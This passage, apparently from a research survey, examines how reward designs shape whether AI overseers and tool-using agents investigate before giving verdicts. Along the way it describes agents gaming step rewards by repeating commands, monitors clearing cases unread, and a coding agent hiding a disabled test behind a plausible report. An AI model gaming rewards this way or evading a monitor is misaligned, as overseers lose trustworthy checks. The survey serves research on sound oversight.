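| Four or more | 50.6% → 5.4% | −20.1 → −2.7 points |

All three versions ended with similar accuracy, between 66.2 and 67.7 per cent, so a trainer who tracked only the reward would not have noticed that one of them had nearly stopped using its tools.

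Hu and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model of training. For a given question, let I be the share of rollouts that use a tool, C the share of those that are right, and D the share of the other rollouts that are right. The average reward is then A = IC + (1 − I)D. If the probability of each rollout grows in proportion to its reward minus A, the share that uses a tool changes at the rate I(C − A), which is equal to

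I(1 − I)(C − D).

Tool use therefore grows only when rollouts with a tool succeed more often than those without. The formula ignores the random sampling of groups and the division by s, but it agrees with the calculation for eight rollouts. Averaged over cases the overseer can't yet tell apart, C is 0.947 and D is 0.98 when it checks once and flags a positive, so checking declines. With two checks, C is 0.9904, which is above D, so checking grows, though very slowly. Growth is slower still when few rollouts check, because I is then close to zero.

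The formula fits the two versions whose tool use fell, since tools had been making their answers much worse. It explains less about the version trained on one-call examples, which used its tools more after GRPO even though they had almost no effect on its accuracy. The reward did not discourage useless calls, so the rate may have been free to drift upwards.

The three sets of examples also differed in how much the model reasoned before each call, averaging 623 tokens in the one-call set and 161 in the set with four or more calls. To test whether this mattered, Hu and colleagues kept only the examples with the most reasoning per call from the set with four or more calls, about a quarter of its text, and repeated them to keep the total amount of training the same. Accuracy after GRPO rose from 66.2 to 69.8 per cent, and access to tools raised accuracy by 1.2 points instead of lowering it by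 2.7. A random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools, calls and lengths reached 68.4 per cent, so more than half of the improvement may have come from the mix of examples rather than the reasoning.

The selected examples did not increase tool use on every benchmark. On questions about charts, the model used tools in 0.6 per cent of answers, down from 2.2 per cent. But it made better use of what the tools returned. On one maths benchmark, it interpreted and applied its code's output correctly 71.3 per cent of the time, up from 41.9 per cent, as judged by GPT-6.1-Sol. A verdict reward can favour reading a log only if the overseer usually reaches a better verdict after reading it. Before reinforcement learning begins, teaching the overseer to interpret logs may therefore do more to keep it investigating than showing it many examples of logs being opened.

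### Gains from the tool and gains in the model

A tool-using agent may become more accurate without becoming better at using its tool. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds of progress in two vision-language models that could crop and enlarge images. They trained the models with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers, and tested them at 21 points in training, each time with and without the tool. The gap between the two scores is the tool's contribution at that point. The change in accuracy with the tool is therefore the change in accuracy without it plus the change in the gap.

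Changes in the gap made up 30 per cent of the total change for one model and 22 per cent for the other. The rest was change in the models' unaided accuracy. When Ma and colleagues repeated the training without a tool, the models reached almost the same unaided accuracy. One reached 64.4 per cent, compared with 63.6 per cent after training with the tool, and the other reached 67.8 per cent, compared with 68.1 per cent.

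They also divided the gap into questions the model got right only when it had the tool and questions it got right only when it didn't. The harm from having the tool decreased during training, but the benefit levelled off in one model and declined in the other, partly because a model that improves without the tool makes fewer mistakes for the tool to correct.

Even so, the models missed many opportunities to use the tool. On three of the benchmarks, there were 370 questions that one model could not answer without the tool, before or after training, and still got wrong when the tool was available. It did not use the tool on 271 of them. Two of the researchers examined a random 100 of those 271 and judged that the model should have used the tool on 82. On the other 99 questions, it enlarged the wrong part of the image 52 times, and 37 times it enlarged the right part but still answered incorrectly.

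Those 82 questions are the clearest sign of under-investigation in these experiments, and they arose even though the model wasn't penalized for using the tool. Calling the tool on all of them might not have produced 82 right answers, because the model often looked in the wrong place when it did look. An overseer with the same weaknesses would need practice at choosing and reading evidence as well as a reason to gather it.

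### What a call adds and what it costs

Much of the difference between these experiments makes sense if we compare the accuracy a tool adds to the model's unaided answer with the downside of calling it. Search added up to 18 points and the calculator six, and agents used both more. Zooming added about one point, and Mini-o3 nearly stopped using it. For two of the versions that Hu and colleagues trained, the tools lowered accuracy, and the models used them much less. None of these outcome rewards included a penalty for each call. The downside was mostly the risk that a call would lead to a wrong answer, which is one of several ways training can discourage a step without an explicit penalty.

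Other results fit this account poorly. The maths agents kept calling tools on problems they could usually solve without them, the SAAS agent kept searching after it had enough evidence, and the model that Ma and colleagues studied failed to use a free tool on questions where it needed help. This is probably because GRPO gives credit to whole rollouts. A redundant search in a successful rollout gets as much credit as the search that found the answer, so the agent may learn to search in general without learning when a search is useful. A tool's average benefit would then affect how often the agent uses it, but not whether it does so on the right questions.

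The comparison also relies partly on benefits measured at the end of training. An agent that stops using a tool gets no further practice with it, so a small benefit at that point may be a result of disuse rather than its cause. A better test would measure the benefit at the start and use it to predict whether tool use will rise or fall. Hu and colleagues come closest, because they measured the benefit before and after GRPO, but they studied only three versions of one model.

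None of these systems is an overseer facing rare violations. When 2 per cent of cases contain violations, investigation can add at most two percentage points of accuracy, and the plan with two checks adds about one, close to what zooming added for Mini-o3. When half the training cases contain violations, a single check adds 37.5 points, more than search added for the search agents. The same verdict reward might therefore train an overseer to stop investigating if violations are rare, but encourage it to investigate if they are common. A trainer could test this by training two copies of an overseer, one on each mixture of cases, and recording how often each investigates.

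## Training experiments that also reward the search

Because an outcome reward also credits lucky guesses, several research groups have added reward terms that depend on how the model investigated. Some reward finding evidence, and others penalise unnecessary calls. Four of these systems are overseers, and the rest are search and coding agents whose trainers faced the same problem.

### A judge that runs code

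In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained TIR-Judge to choose the best of several answers to a prompt. The judge can write and run Python code before it decides. In one test case, the prompt asked for a letter written entirely in capitals with at least 40 Os. TIR-Judge wrote a short program, which counted 58 and 60 Os in the two answers and showed that only one answer was all in capitals. The model it was trained from counted by reading, got 23 and 20, and picked the wrong answer.

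The reward for a rollout is

R = Rc × (0.1 + 0.9 × [Rt = 1 and Rf = 1]).

Rc is 1 if the judge picks the answer labelled as better, and 0 otherwise. The expression in square brackets is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 if either fails. Rt is 1 if the judge makes no more than three calls and all its code runs without errors. Rf is 1 if the output has the correct format and, on prompts about safety or general helpfulness, the judge uses no tools. A wrong verdict therefore earns 0, while a right verdict earns 1 if the judge meets every condition and 0.1 if it breaks any.

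A judge that never runs code meets the condition on tools automatically, so the formula contains no bonus for investigating. Running code is worthwhile only if it improves the verdict enough to outweigh the risk of an error. Before training, about 5 per cent of the model's code had syntax errors. At that rate, a judge that is right 66 per cent of the time without code must be right more than 69 per cent of the time with it for running code to be worthwhile.

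The limit of three calls is close to a prohibition. When there are two answers to choose from, a judge can expect a reward of 0.5 by guessing after its third call but can get at most 0.1 after a fourth, so it does better to guess even when a fourth call would settle the question. Guessing is also better than making any call on a safety prompt, even if an answer's safety depends on what its code does when run. Some limit is still useful. Xu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes became less accurate with tools because it made so many calls that it ran out of turns.

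The training method also favours short investigations. Between rounds of reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues sampled four rollouts for each prompt and discarded those with a wrong verdict or faulty code. They kept one of the rest, preferring the shortest or the one with the fewest calls, and trained the original model to imitate it. For example, the model might guess without running code in one of the four rollouts, and run code and reach the right verdict in the other three. The guess would be right half the time, and a correct guess would usually be the shortest rollout. Unchecked verdicts would then make up a quarter of the samples but about half of the examples the model imitates.

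Even so, TIR-Judge learned to use code well. Before training, a code tool hardly changed the eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of reasoning and instruction-following tests (65.5 per cent without it, 65.7 with it). After training, accuracy was 75.7 per cent. Xu and colleagues also repeated the training on the same data with code switched off. The judge with code was consistently more accurate on reasoning and on following instructions, while the judge without it was slightly better on chat and safety. TIR-Judge probably kept running code because a short program often settled which answer was better. After that, looking further could only put its reward at risk, so the judge would be little help to a principal who also wanted to know what was wrong with the winning answer.

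### A bonus that depends on the verdict

In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to compare long answers to questions that require outside knowledge. The judge, OpenReward, can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature. To produce the labels, the researchers had a language model answer each question twice, once with a source document and once without, and treated the answer written with the document as the better one.

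The judge is rewarded only when its verdict is correct. It then receives 1, plus a bonus weighted at 0.5 for choosing suitable tools, such as the medical search for a health question.

Hu and colleagues compared this with two simpler rewards. When they rewarded only the verdict, the judge avoided its tools, wrote shorter responses and became noticeably less accurate, a pattern they call "lazy searching". The judge searched excessively when they also gave the bonus after wrong verdicts. Doubling the weight of the original bonus made no statistically significant difference.

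To see why the condition matters, suppose a judge is right 60 per cent of the time if it doesn't search or ignores the results, and 90 per cent of the time if it searches and reads them. Its average reward would be as follows.

| Reward | No search | Search, ignore the results | Search, read the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Bonus after any verdict | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
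| Bonus after a right verdict | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.35 |

The unconditional bonus makes searching more attractive but leaves the gain from reading at 0.30, which is the multitask problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. Giving the bonus only when the verdict is correct raises that gain to 0.45. In groups where every verdict is wrong, an unconditional bonus is the only difference in reward between rollouts, so GRPO teaches the judge to search without teaching it to judge. Even with the condition, the judge has an incentive to search without reading the results, which earns 0.90 compared with 0.60 for not searching.

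The lazy version is the most direct sign so far that a verdict reward can make an overseer investigate too little. It is also puzzling, because a verdict reward should have encouraged searching, which made verdicts much more accurate. OpenReward was right in 91.3 per cent of comparisons, while a judge of the same size that Hu and colleagues trained on the same pairs without tools was right in 68.0 per cent. The likely explanation is that searching helped much less at the start of training. Large models with no training in this task gained between 2 and 9 points from searching. A small model that can't yet interpret what it retrieves may gain nothing, and it may stop searching before it has learned how.

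The 23-point advantage may not extend to other kinds of overseer. One answer in each pair was written from a document, and a search may retrieve that document or a very similar one. On two benchmarks built differently, OpenReward averaged 78.5 per cent, almost the same as the best judge without tools (78.1 per cent).

### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

*Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a fact-checking model for the evidence it cited, which is a better sign of a good investigation than choosing the right search engine. The model receives a claim, searches a collection of texts up to three times, and answers "support", "refute" or "not enough information". It also lists the passages its verdict rests on, and the trainers compare this list with one made by human annotators.

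The reward is the sum of three terms. A correct format earns 1. The evidence term is the number of passages on both the model's list and the annotated list, divided by the number on either, so it rewards finding the right passages and penalises citing irrelevant ones. A correct label earns 2, multiplied by a validity weight. For "support" and "refute", this weight is 1 if the model cites all the annotated passages, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise. For "not enough information", it is always 1, because such claims often have no clear evidence to cite.

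The table gives the total for a claim that two passages refute, assuming correct format and no irrelevant citations.

| Verdict | Passages cited | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Refute (right) | Both | 4 |
| Refute (right) | One | 1.5 |
| Refute (right) | None | 1 |
| Support (wrong) | Both | 2 |

A wrong verdict with complete evidence earns a higher reward than a right one with half the evidence, whereas under the outcome reward the right verdict would earn more.

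He and colleagues removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. Without the evidence term, the quality of the model's citations improved for about 40 training steps and then declined, while with the term it kept improving. When they removed the validity weight but kept the evidence term, one of the two models they trained began to cite all the needed passages much less often after about 60 steps. It partly recovered but never caught up with the version that had the weight. Making the label's reward depend on the evidence did more to stop the model taking a shortcut to the label than a separate reward for evidence, which was not enough on its own. OpenReward does the reverse and makes the reward for searching depend on the verdict.

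The full reward improved the evidence far more than the verdicts. On FEVER, a set of short claims, a three-billion-parameter model gave the right label for 62.8 per cent of claims before training and 69.6 per cent after. The share with both the right label and the right evidence rose from 19.0 to 49.1 per cent. A version trained on claims with the evidence already supplied, which never practised searching, reached 67.2 per cent for labels and 30.1 per cent for both. A trainer who looked only at verdicts would have seen little difference between the two trained versions, though the one trained with the full reward was much better at finding the right evidence.

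The exception for "not enough information" may have encouraged the model to choose that verdict when it failed to find the annotated evidence. On EX-FEVER, where claims combine several facts, the share of "not enough information" claims that the model handled correctly rose by 25 percentage points, compared with 11 for supported claims and 6 for refuted ones. He and colleagues suggest that training made the model more cautious. But the reward could also explain the difference, because this is the only verdict that earns its full reward without that evidence.

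For a monitor, "clear" would be the verdict with this advantage. A disabled test can prove a violation, but there may be no single file that proves that nothing is wrong. If a trainer demands evidence for flags but not for clearances, an unsure monitor has a new reason to clear.

He and colleagues also filtered the labelled claims. They gave GPT-4o each claim with its evidence and kept only those it judged entirely correctly, about 70 per cent. This removes many annotation errors, but also cases that GPT-4o finds hard, which may be where a principal most needs a better overseer.

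### A discount for unnecessary calls

*ToolSciVer* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) took an approach closer to TIR-Judge's. Its model checks claims about scientific papers against the papers' tables, charts and figures. The model can extract a row or column of a table, convert a chart into text, or enlarge part of a figure.

ToolSciVer compares the number of calls in each rollout with the smallest number in any correct rollout on the same claim. If some rollout was right without any calls, a right answer with one call keeps 90 per cent of its reward, and one with three calls keeps 65 per cent. If the smallest number was one, a right answer with one call keeps its full reward, and one with three calls keeps 71 per cent. SAAS has a similar penalty, but applies it in full only if at least two attempts succeed without searching, whereas ToolSciVer requires only one. Because there are only two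 possible verdicts, a rollout that guesses without making any calls has an even chance of being right and triggering the full penalty for rollouts that made calls.

Adding the discount reduced the average number of calls per claim from 1.05 to 0.74. Accuracy rose from 77.0 to 81.2 per cent on one benchmark and from 73.5 to 78.6 per cent on another. The full model's reasoning or tool results contained the evidence the claim required in 90 per cent of 300 sampled cases, compared with 83 per cent for the original model working without tools.

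Training also made the model better at using evidence it already had. When Zhou and colleagues removed the images and tools and supplied the decisive evidence as text, the trained model was right 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 60.3 per cent for the original model. A model that reads a chart more reliably needs to call a tool less often, as with Mini-o3 and its zoom. But a monitor still has to open a file to read it, so the same discount could remove calls that it needs.

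### Training the search before the answer

Search agents are not overseers, but their trainers often know exactly which text an agent should have found. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used that knowledge in *Beyond Outcome Reward* to separate learning to search from learning to answer.

They began by training agents on an outcome reward and examining how they searched. They counted a rollout as deficient if the agent did not search at all, sent the same query twice, or sent an invalid query, such as a blank one or one with a broken tag. For a three-billion-parameter agent, 23.4 per cent of rollouts were deficient. These ended in a right answer 19.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.0 per cent for the others. Part of that gap may arise because hard questions lead to both repeated queries and wrong answers. Two thirds of the rollouts that failed to retrieve the answer had none of the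 three faults, so an agent can avoid all three and still search poorly.

Their alternative, DeSA, has two stages. In the first, the agent earns a reward of 1 if the text it retrieves contains the correct answer, whether or not the agent then gives that answer. The second stage uses the ordinary outcome reward.

| Three-billion-parameter agent | Deficient rollouts | Rollouts that retrieved the answer | Right answers |
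|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 23.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% |
| DeSA, after the search stage | 14.6% | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| DeSA, after the answer stage | 7.0% | 64.5% | 40.3% |

Deficient rollouts became even rarer during the answer stage, when the trainers rewarded only the answer. The same outcome reward had produced far more of them in an agent that had not first learned to search. *PRIOR* similarly reported that the effect of an outcome reward on tool use depended on the examples a model had learned from beforehand. An agent can therefore keep good search habits when trained on verdicts, at least if the search remains useful.

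The order of the stages mattered too. With all seven sets of test questions weighted equally, DeSA's accuracy was 36.3 per cent, compared with 35.0 per cent for an agent that received both rewards at once and 33.6 per cent for one trained on outcomes alone. These differences are small, but DeSA also beat outcome reward in a seven-billion-parameter agent, by 41.8 per cent to 39.6 per cent.

The search stage can also last too long. After about 50 steps, the share of correct answers dropped suddenly, while the share of rollouts that retrieved the answer kept rising. The agent had learned to collect the search reward at the expense of answering. When Wang and colleagues started the answer stage after this point, the agent took much longer to recover and its training was less stable.

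A trainer could apply the same method to a monitor by planting violations. The trainer would reward the monitor in the search stage for opening the file that contains the planted violation, and in the verdict stage for flagging the right cases. The search stage could use only planted cases, so that the rarity of violations would not be a problem while the monitor learned where to look. The trainer would have to track verdict accuracy throughout, in case the monitor began to open files and ignore what they contained.

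### Crediting the step that found the evidence

DeSA gives one reward for the whole search, so a useless query in a successful search still gets full credit. In *EG-GRPO*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to credit individual steps. They trained agents on difficult questions built from chains of facts. One example asks for an academic journal, identified through a concert tour, a film about an American president and an article with "polyphony" in its title. Answering it depends on seven facts, such as the year the tour ended. The researchers know all seven because they used them to write the question.

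After each rollout, a language model reads the search results and identifies the first result that supports each fact. If a question has K facts, the step that first finds a fact earns 1/K. Finding it again earns nothing, so the agent can't gain by repeating a successful query.

Earlier steps get part of the return from later discoveries. Suppose there are four facts, and the agent finds one at step 2 and another at step 4. Step 4 has a return of 0.25. Step 3 found nothing, but its return is 0.95 × 0.25, or about 0.24, because it may have led to the discovery at step 4. The algorithm then compares each step with steps from other rollouts that had already found the same facts. If there are too few of these, it uses steps whose rollouts had found the same number of facts or, if those are also too few, all steps on the same question. It adds half of the resulting credit to the credit that GRPO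 gives the whole rollout.

During training with plain GRPO, tool calls fell sharply, and the share of needed facts that the agent found did not rise consistently. With step credit, calls fell more gradually and the share of facts found rose steadily. The final scores suggest that plain GRPO removed some useful calls, rather than just making the agent more efficient. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, a four-billion-parameter agent answered 45.9 per cent of questions correctly when trained with step credit, compared with 34.8 per cent under plain GRPO. The gain averaged about 5 points over five tests and was 1.3 points on the hardest.

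Raising the weight on step credit from one half to one lowered the agent's GAIA score to 37.2 per cent. Luo and colleagues suggest that too much emphasis on gathering facts interferes with combining them. The listed facts are also an imperfect guide to what an agent needs. In a sample of the training questions, the median correct rollout had found only 42 per cent of the listed facts, compared with 26 per cent for incorrect rollouts. Veri-R1 withholds the reward for the label unless the model cites more than half of the evidence. A rule that strict would have denied credit to many correct answers here.

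### How rewarded steps can be gamed

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents can earn rewards for steps without doing the work. The method divides a task into stages, such as exploring the program and testing a repair, and rewards the agent for reaching each stage's goal. Software checks some of these goals, and a language model judges the rest. If a goal requires repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, the agent can run the same test command several times without changing anything, and the judge may accept this. A monitor could similarly rerun the payment program's tests five times without opening the test file.

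Their answer is to give each tool call a reward that is never positive. Automatic checks assign −1 or less to calls that match certain patterns, such as repeating the same command several times in a row or running a command that does nothing. Every other call receives no adjustment, so the agent cannot accumulate reward by making more calls.

Reaching a stage's goal still earns a positive reward, but a smaller one if the whole task fails. Success at the whole task earns 1 and failure −1. Reaching a stage's goal adds 0.5 if the task succeeds and 0.2 if it fails, and missing the goal subtracts the same amount. A step in a successful attempt therefore earns 1.5 or 0.5, and a step in a failed attempt earns −0.8 or −1.2. An agent that fails the task earns less than one that solves it, even if the judge decides that it reached every stage's goal.

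The stage rewards and penalties apply only to groups in which every attempt failed or at least three quarters succeeded. In other groups, the outcomes differ enough for the agent to learn from them, so the trainers use the outcome alone. With this method, Wang, Friedland and colleagues raised scores on tests of software engineering and command-line work by an average of 9.9 points over the original models. That gain comes from the whole method, including the planning stage and the way it compares attempts, so we can't tell from it how much the penalties contributed.

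Penalties are harder to exploit than bonuses, but if calls can only lose reward, a monitor's safest policy is to make none. *Beyond Outcome Reward* provides some evidence of this problem in search agents. Wang, Wei and colleagues tried subtracting 0.2 during the search stage from every rollout with a duplicate or invalid query. This reduced the share of such rollouts at the end of that stage from 14.6 to 5.1 per cent, but the agent also improved more slowly at retrieving the answer, and its final accuracy was 34.7 per cent instead of 36.3. Penalties therefore seem better suited to protecting a positive reward from exploitation than to replacing it. They also apply only to patterns the trainer has listed, so a monitor could avoid a check for repeated commands by changing an irrelevant detail each time.

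### What these rewards would do when violations are rare

None of the four trained overseers faced rare violations in its tests. TIR-Judge and OpenReward compared answers, and every comparison included a worse answer. He and colleagues tested Veri-R1 on equal numbers of claims with each label. ToolSciVer judged claims that were either supported or refuted. Neither label can have been very rare in its main benchmark, because if more than 81 per cent of the claims had shared a label, a model that always gave that label would have beaten the trained one.

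Some of these rewards would probably fail in the example where 2 per cent of cases contain violations and the two-check plan raises accuracy only from 98 to 99.04 per cent.

TIR-Judge's reward gives a right verdict only 0.1 if any of the code fails. Even if a failed check never changed the verdict, the two-check plan would be better than clearing everything only if fewer than about 1.1 per cent of checks failed. After training, 1.2 per cent of TIR-Judge's code still had syntax errors. Training on the shortest correct rollout would discourage investigation more. If one of every four rollouts cleared the case unread, that rollout would be correct in 98 per cent of cases and would usually be the shortest. Nearly all the training examples would then show an overseer clearing a case without reading it.

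ToolSciVer's discount would have much the same effect. Whenever one rollout cleared a clean case without reading it, every other rollout would lose about 0.1 for making a single check. That is ten times the largest penalty at which the two-check plan is worthwhile.

OpenReward's bonus would keep the overseer making calls but give it little reason to use the results. An overseer that made a suitable call, ignored the result and cleared every case would earn 1.470 on average, while one that followed the two-check plan would earn 1.486. Requiring a correct verdict for the bonus does little to prevent this when almost every verdict is correct anyway.

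Credit for steps is more promising, because it can distinguish between rollouts that reach the same verdict. EG-GRPO calculates step credit separately, so it could favour rollouts that investigated, even in the roughly 95 per cent of groups whose verdicts all earn the same reward. A clean case contains no violation, but the trainer could list facts that rule one out, such as that the test file is unchanged and that the tests pass when the monitor reruns them. The overseer would then earn credit for establishing these facts before clearing the case. But it might learn to check only the facts that trainers tend to list, so the trainer would need to vary both the planted violations and the list.

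| Design | What it rewards or penalises besides the verdict | Effect on search | Effect on accuracy | Rare violations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Penalises failed code, more than three calls, and any call on safety or helpfulness prompts | Learned to use code, in short investigations | Better than the same training without code on reasoning, slightly worse on chat and safety | No |
| OpenReward | Rewards suitable tools if the verdict is right | Kept searching, but avoided tools when only the verdict counted | 91.3%, against 68.0% for a judge trained on the same pairs without tools | No |
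| Veri-R1 | Rewards citing the annotated evidence | Right label with right evidence on FEVER: 19.0% → 49.1% | Right labels on FEVER: 62.8% → 69.6% | No |
| ToolSciVer | Penalises more calls than the shortest correct rollout | 1.05 → 0.74 calls per claim | 77.0% → 81.2% | No |
| DeSA | Rewards retrieving the answer, in an earlier stage | Deficient rollouts: 23.4% → 7.0% | 36.0% → 40.3% | Not an overseer |
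| EG-GRPO | Rewards the step that first finds each fact | Calls fell more slowly than under plain GRPO | GAIA: 34.8% → 45.9% | Not an overseer |

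## Tests of whether stopping and verdicts follow the evidence

The training experiments mostly measured how often agents were right and how many calls they made. These measurements don't show what makes an agent stop or what its verdict depends on. Suppose three monitors with a limit of five tool calls are equally accurate and use about five calls on most cases. One always stops after five calls, another stops only because it has reached the limit, and the third usually needs about five calls to find enough evidence. Their accuracy and call counts would look the same until someone raised the limit or a log server went down.

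To test whether an agent's stopping and verdicts follow the evidence, an experimenter can change one thing, such as the result of a call, and check whether the agent then behaves differently. This is more informative than records of ordinary behaviour, which cannot settle the question, since Fudenberg and colleagues proved that any pattern of stopping is optimal for some schedule of costs.

### A source that fails on purpose

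In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool whose failures the researchers controlled. Each question required facts from two of ten short paragraphs, and the agent had eight actions, including its answer. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question. The tool never failed in some runs and always failed in others. In the rest, it either recovered after one, two or three failures or failed from the third result onwards. To do well across all the runs, an agent therefore had to tell temporary failures from lasting ones.

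To learn how the agents judged each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the last result was useful. The original agent never saw this question, so it could not affect what the agent did next. The agents whose judgments the researchers recorded called a failed source's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Most of these agents also recognised a relevant paragraph at least 77 per cent of the time when they first retrieved it, so they were not simply calling everything useless.

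The agents rarely acted on these judgments. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7 per cent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and used up its budget on 282 of them. When the researchers made it answer after the fifth useless result, it got 114 of the 284 right from memory alone.

To test whether agents keep searching because they expect the next search to succeed, the researchers asked three of the smaller models to estimate their chance of success if they kept searching and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 decision points, but it answered at only 32 of them. *SAAS* had already found agents searching after they had enough evidence, but here the agents kept searching a source they judged useless.

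### Comparing agents at the same step

A longer run of useless results also means more time has passed, so an agent that stops based only on elapsed time can seem to respond to evidence. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared agents at the same step. For example, after four results, an agent might have judged all four useless in one history and only the second useful in another. The measure Δ is the probability of answering after the first kind of history minus the probability after the second, averaged over decisions made after three to six results.

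An agent that gives up on a source as failures accumulate has a positive Δ, while one that stops after a fixed number of steps has a Δ of zero. In simulations, an agent that answered after five useless results in a row had a Δ of +0.38, and one that always answered at its sixth action had a Δ of zero.

| What the researchers changed | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
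| Nothing | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Allowed answers from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Also stated the budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Also stated a price per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Stated a stopping rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Showed the count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | Not tested |
| Enforced the stopping rule | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

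Without any change, all four models had a slightly negative Δ. This could mean they stopped sensibly once they found something useful, so the researchers also estimated the effect of useless results separately from that of an earlier useful one. Each further useless result lowered the three smaller models' probability of answering by only 0.01 to 0.02.

The original instructions left out the budget and the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search was not clearly a mistake. When the researchers added both and displayed the remaining actions, the smaller models did answer, but mostly with their last action. With the budget doubled, these models answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and made about twice as many calls on a failing source, but they were no more accurate. An overseer that behaved this way would use all the turns it was allowed,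 and a trainer could mistake its long investigations for careful ones.

Stating a penalty of 0.05 per call, against a reward of 1 for a right answer, did not make the smaller models stop earlier. It led Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer nearly every question, regardless of the evidence. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 only partly followed the stated rule to answer after five useless results in a row. The other two models answered early whether or not they had judged the results useless.

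Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode did not solve the problem either. The model then answered from memory on 97 per cent of questions with a failing source, up from 11 per cent, but it also answered before seeing any real result on 47 per cent of questions where the source would have recovered after two failures.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found a similar gap between what a model registers and what it does. A simple classifier could detect from a model's internal activity whether it needed a tool, even when the model did not act accordingly. If an overseer stops at the wrong time, it is therefore worth checking whether it can already recognise good evidence before training it further on that skill.

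### Enforcing the rule

In Zhang and colleagues' last condition, the software removed every action except answering once an agent had judged five results in a row useless. Average success across the six kinds of run rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four models in the table and Claude Haiku 4.5. This gain is more informative than the positive Δ, which was expected because the software did the stopping. Using the agents' real judgments also worked better, by 1 to 3 points, than using random "useless" signals at the same average rate, so the timing of the stop mattered as well as its frequency.

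Success rates alone would not have distinguished this rule from a deadline. Stating the budget worked almost as well as enforcing the rule for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and better for Qwen2.5-7B (32.8 per cent against 23.7). But doubling the budget did not delay the enforced stop. Combining the rule with a stated budget raised Qwen2.5-7B to 37.5 per cent, because its main fault without a stated budget was answering too early.

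The limit of five suits sources that recover within three failures. When the source recovered only after five failures, the rule stopped the attempts just too soon and reduced success by 21 points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B. A trainer would have to set the limit based on experience with how the overseer's tools fail.

The rule worked even better on fact-checking, which is more like an overseer's task than the others are. Agents had to decide whether evidence supported or refuted each of 292 claims, half of them supported and half refuted. When the rule was not enforced, they gave a verdict after five useless results on at most 3 per cent of claims. Enforcing it raised average success by 13 to 20 points.

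Much of that gain comes from guessing, since a verdict chosen at random is right half the time. If only 2 per cent of cases contained violations, an overseer that the software forced to answer could clear every case without seeing any evidence and be right 98 per cent of the time. After a tool fails, it would be safer to make the overseer try another source or refer the case to a person. Simply offering another source may not be enough, since Llama-3.1-8B, with a second, working search tool available, had switched to it by the fourth action on only 17 per cent of questions.

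Search-R1, the search agent trained on an outcome reward, answered on 18 per cent of questions after five useless results, more often than all but one of the other six agents. On a failing source, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27 per cent of questions and searched until the end on 45 per cent. At the same step, it was no more likely to answer when the source had failed from the start than when it had failed later. It had therefore learned to search from its outcome reward without learning when a source was no longer worth searching. However, Search-R1 also called 89 per cent of real results useless, so its failure to act on such judgments means less than the same failure in the other agents.

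The other exception was Claude Sonnet 5, the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting. It still used its whole budget on 45 per cent of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. The researchers tested it on only 100 questions, but the result suggests that a more capable model may learn some of this behaviour without an external rule.

### Agents that stop too soon

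Persisting with a broken tool is searching too much, but the main concern with a verdict reward is that an overseer will search too little. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) found agents stopping too early in *CAVEAT*, a study using simulated online shops. An agent had to buy the one product that best met a customer's stated wishes, such as the lightest laptop under a certain price. One version of the shop used eight common ways of steering customers, including paid placement and hidden charges, while the other sold the same products without steering.

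The hardest tasks had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, using high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90 per cent of attempts without steering and in none of 50 attempts with it. All 50 failures ended on the first page, where the agent bought a product that met the basic requirements and missed a better one further down.

This does not prove that the agent searched thoroughly when nobody steered it, since a neutral ranking may make the best product easier to find. In a separate test with smaller catalogues, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored position near the top. Before the move, the agent looked at the product in 45 of 60 attempts and never bought it. Afterwards, it looked at the product in all 60 and bought it in 48. Position therefore affected how the agent judged a product as well as whether it looked at it.

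An overseer may face the same problem, because the system under review influences what the overseer sees first. A coding agent writes the closing report, names the files and determines what appears at the top of a log. If the overseer stops investigating at the first acceptable explanation, the agent can hide a disabled test by supplying that explanation.

This may also explain why some agents stop too early while others search too long. An agent whose search tool fails gets nothing that resembles an answer, so it keeps searching, while a shopping agent sees an acceptable product on the first page and stops. Both would be responding to whether they have an acceptable answer rather than to the value of looking further. An overseer begins with an acceptable answer, "clear", and often with a report that supports it. If this explanation is right, overseers are more likely to stop too early than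 to search too long.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of stopping in tasks such as deciding whether to refund a duplicate charge. Its benchmark, SafeActBench, lists the facts an agent must establish before each action. It also records which observation established each fact and for which item, so reading the amount of one charge does not count as evidence about another. A program checks the record without using a language model's judgment.

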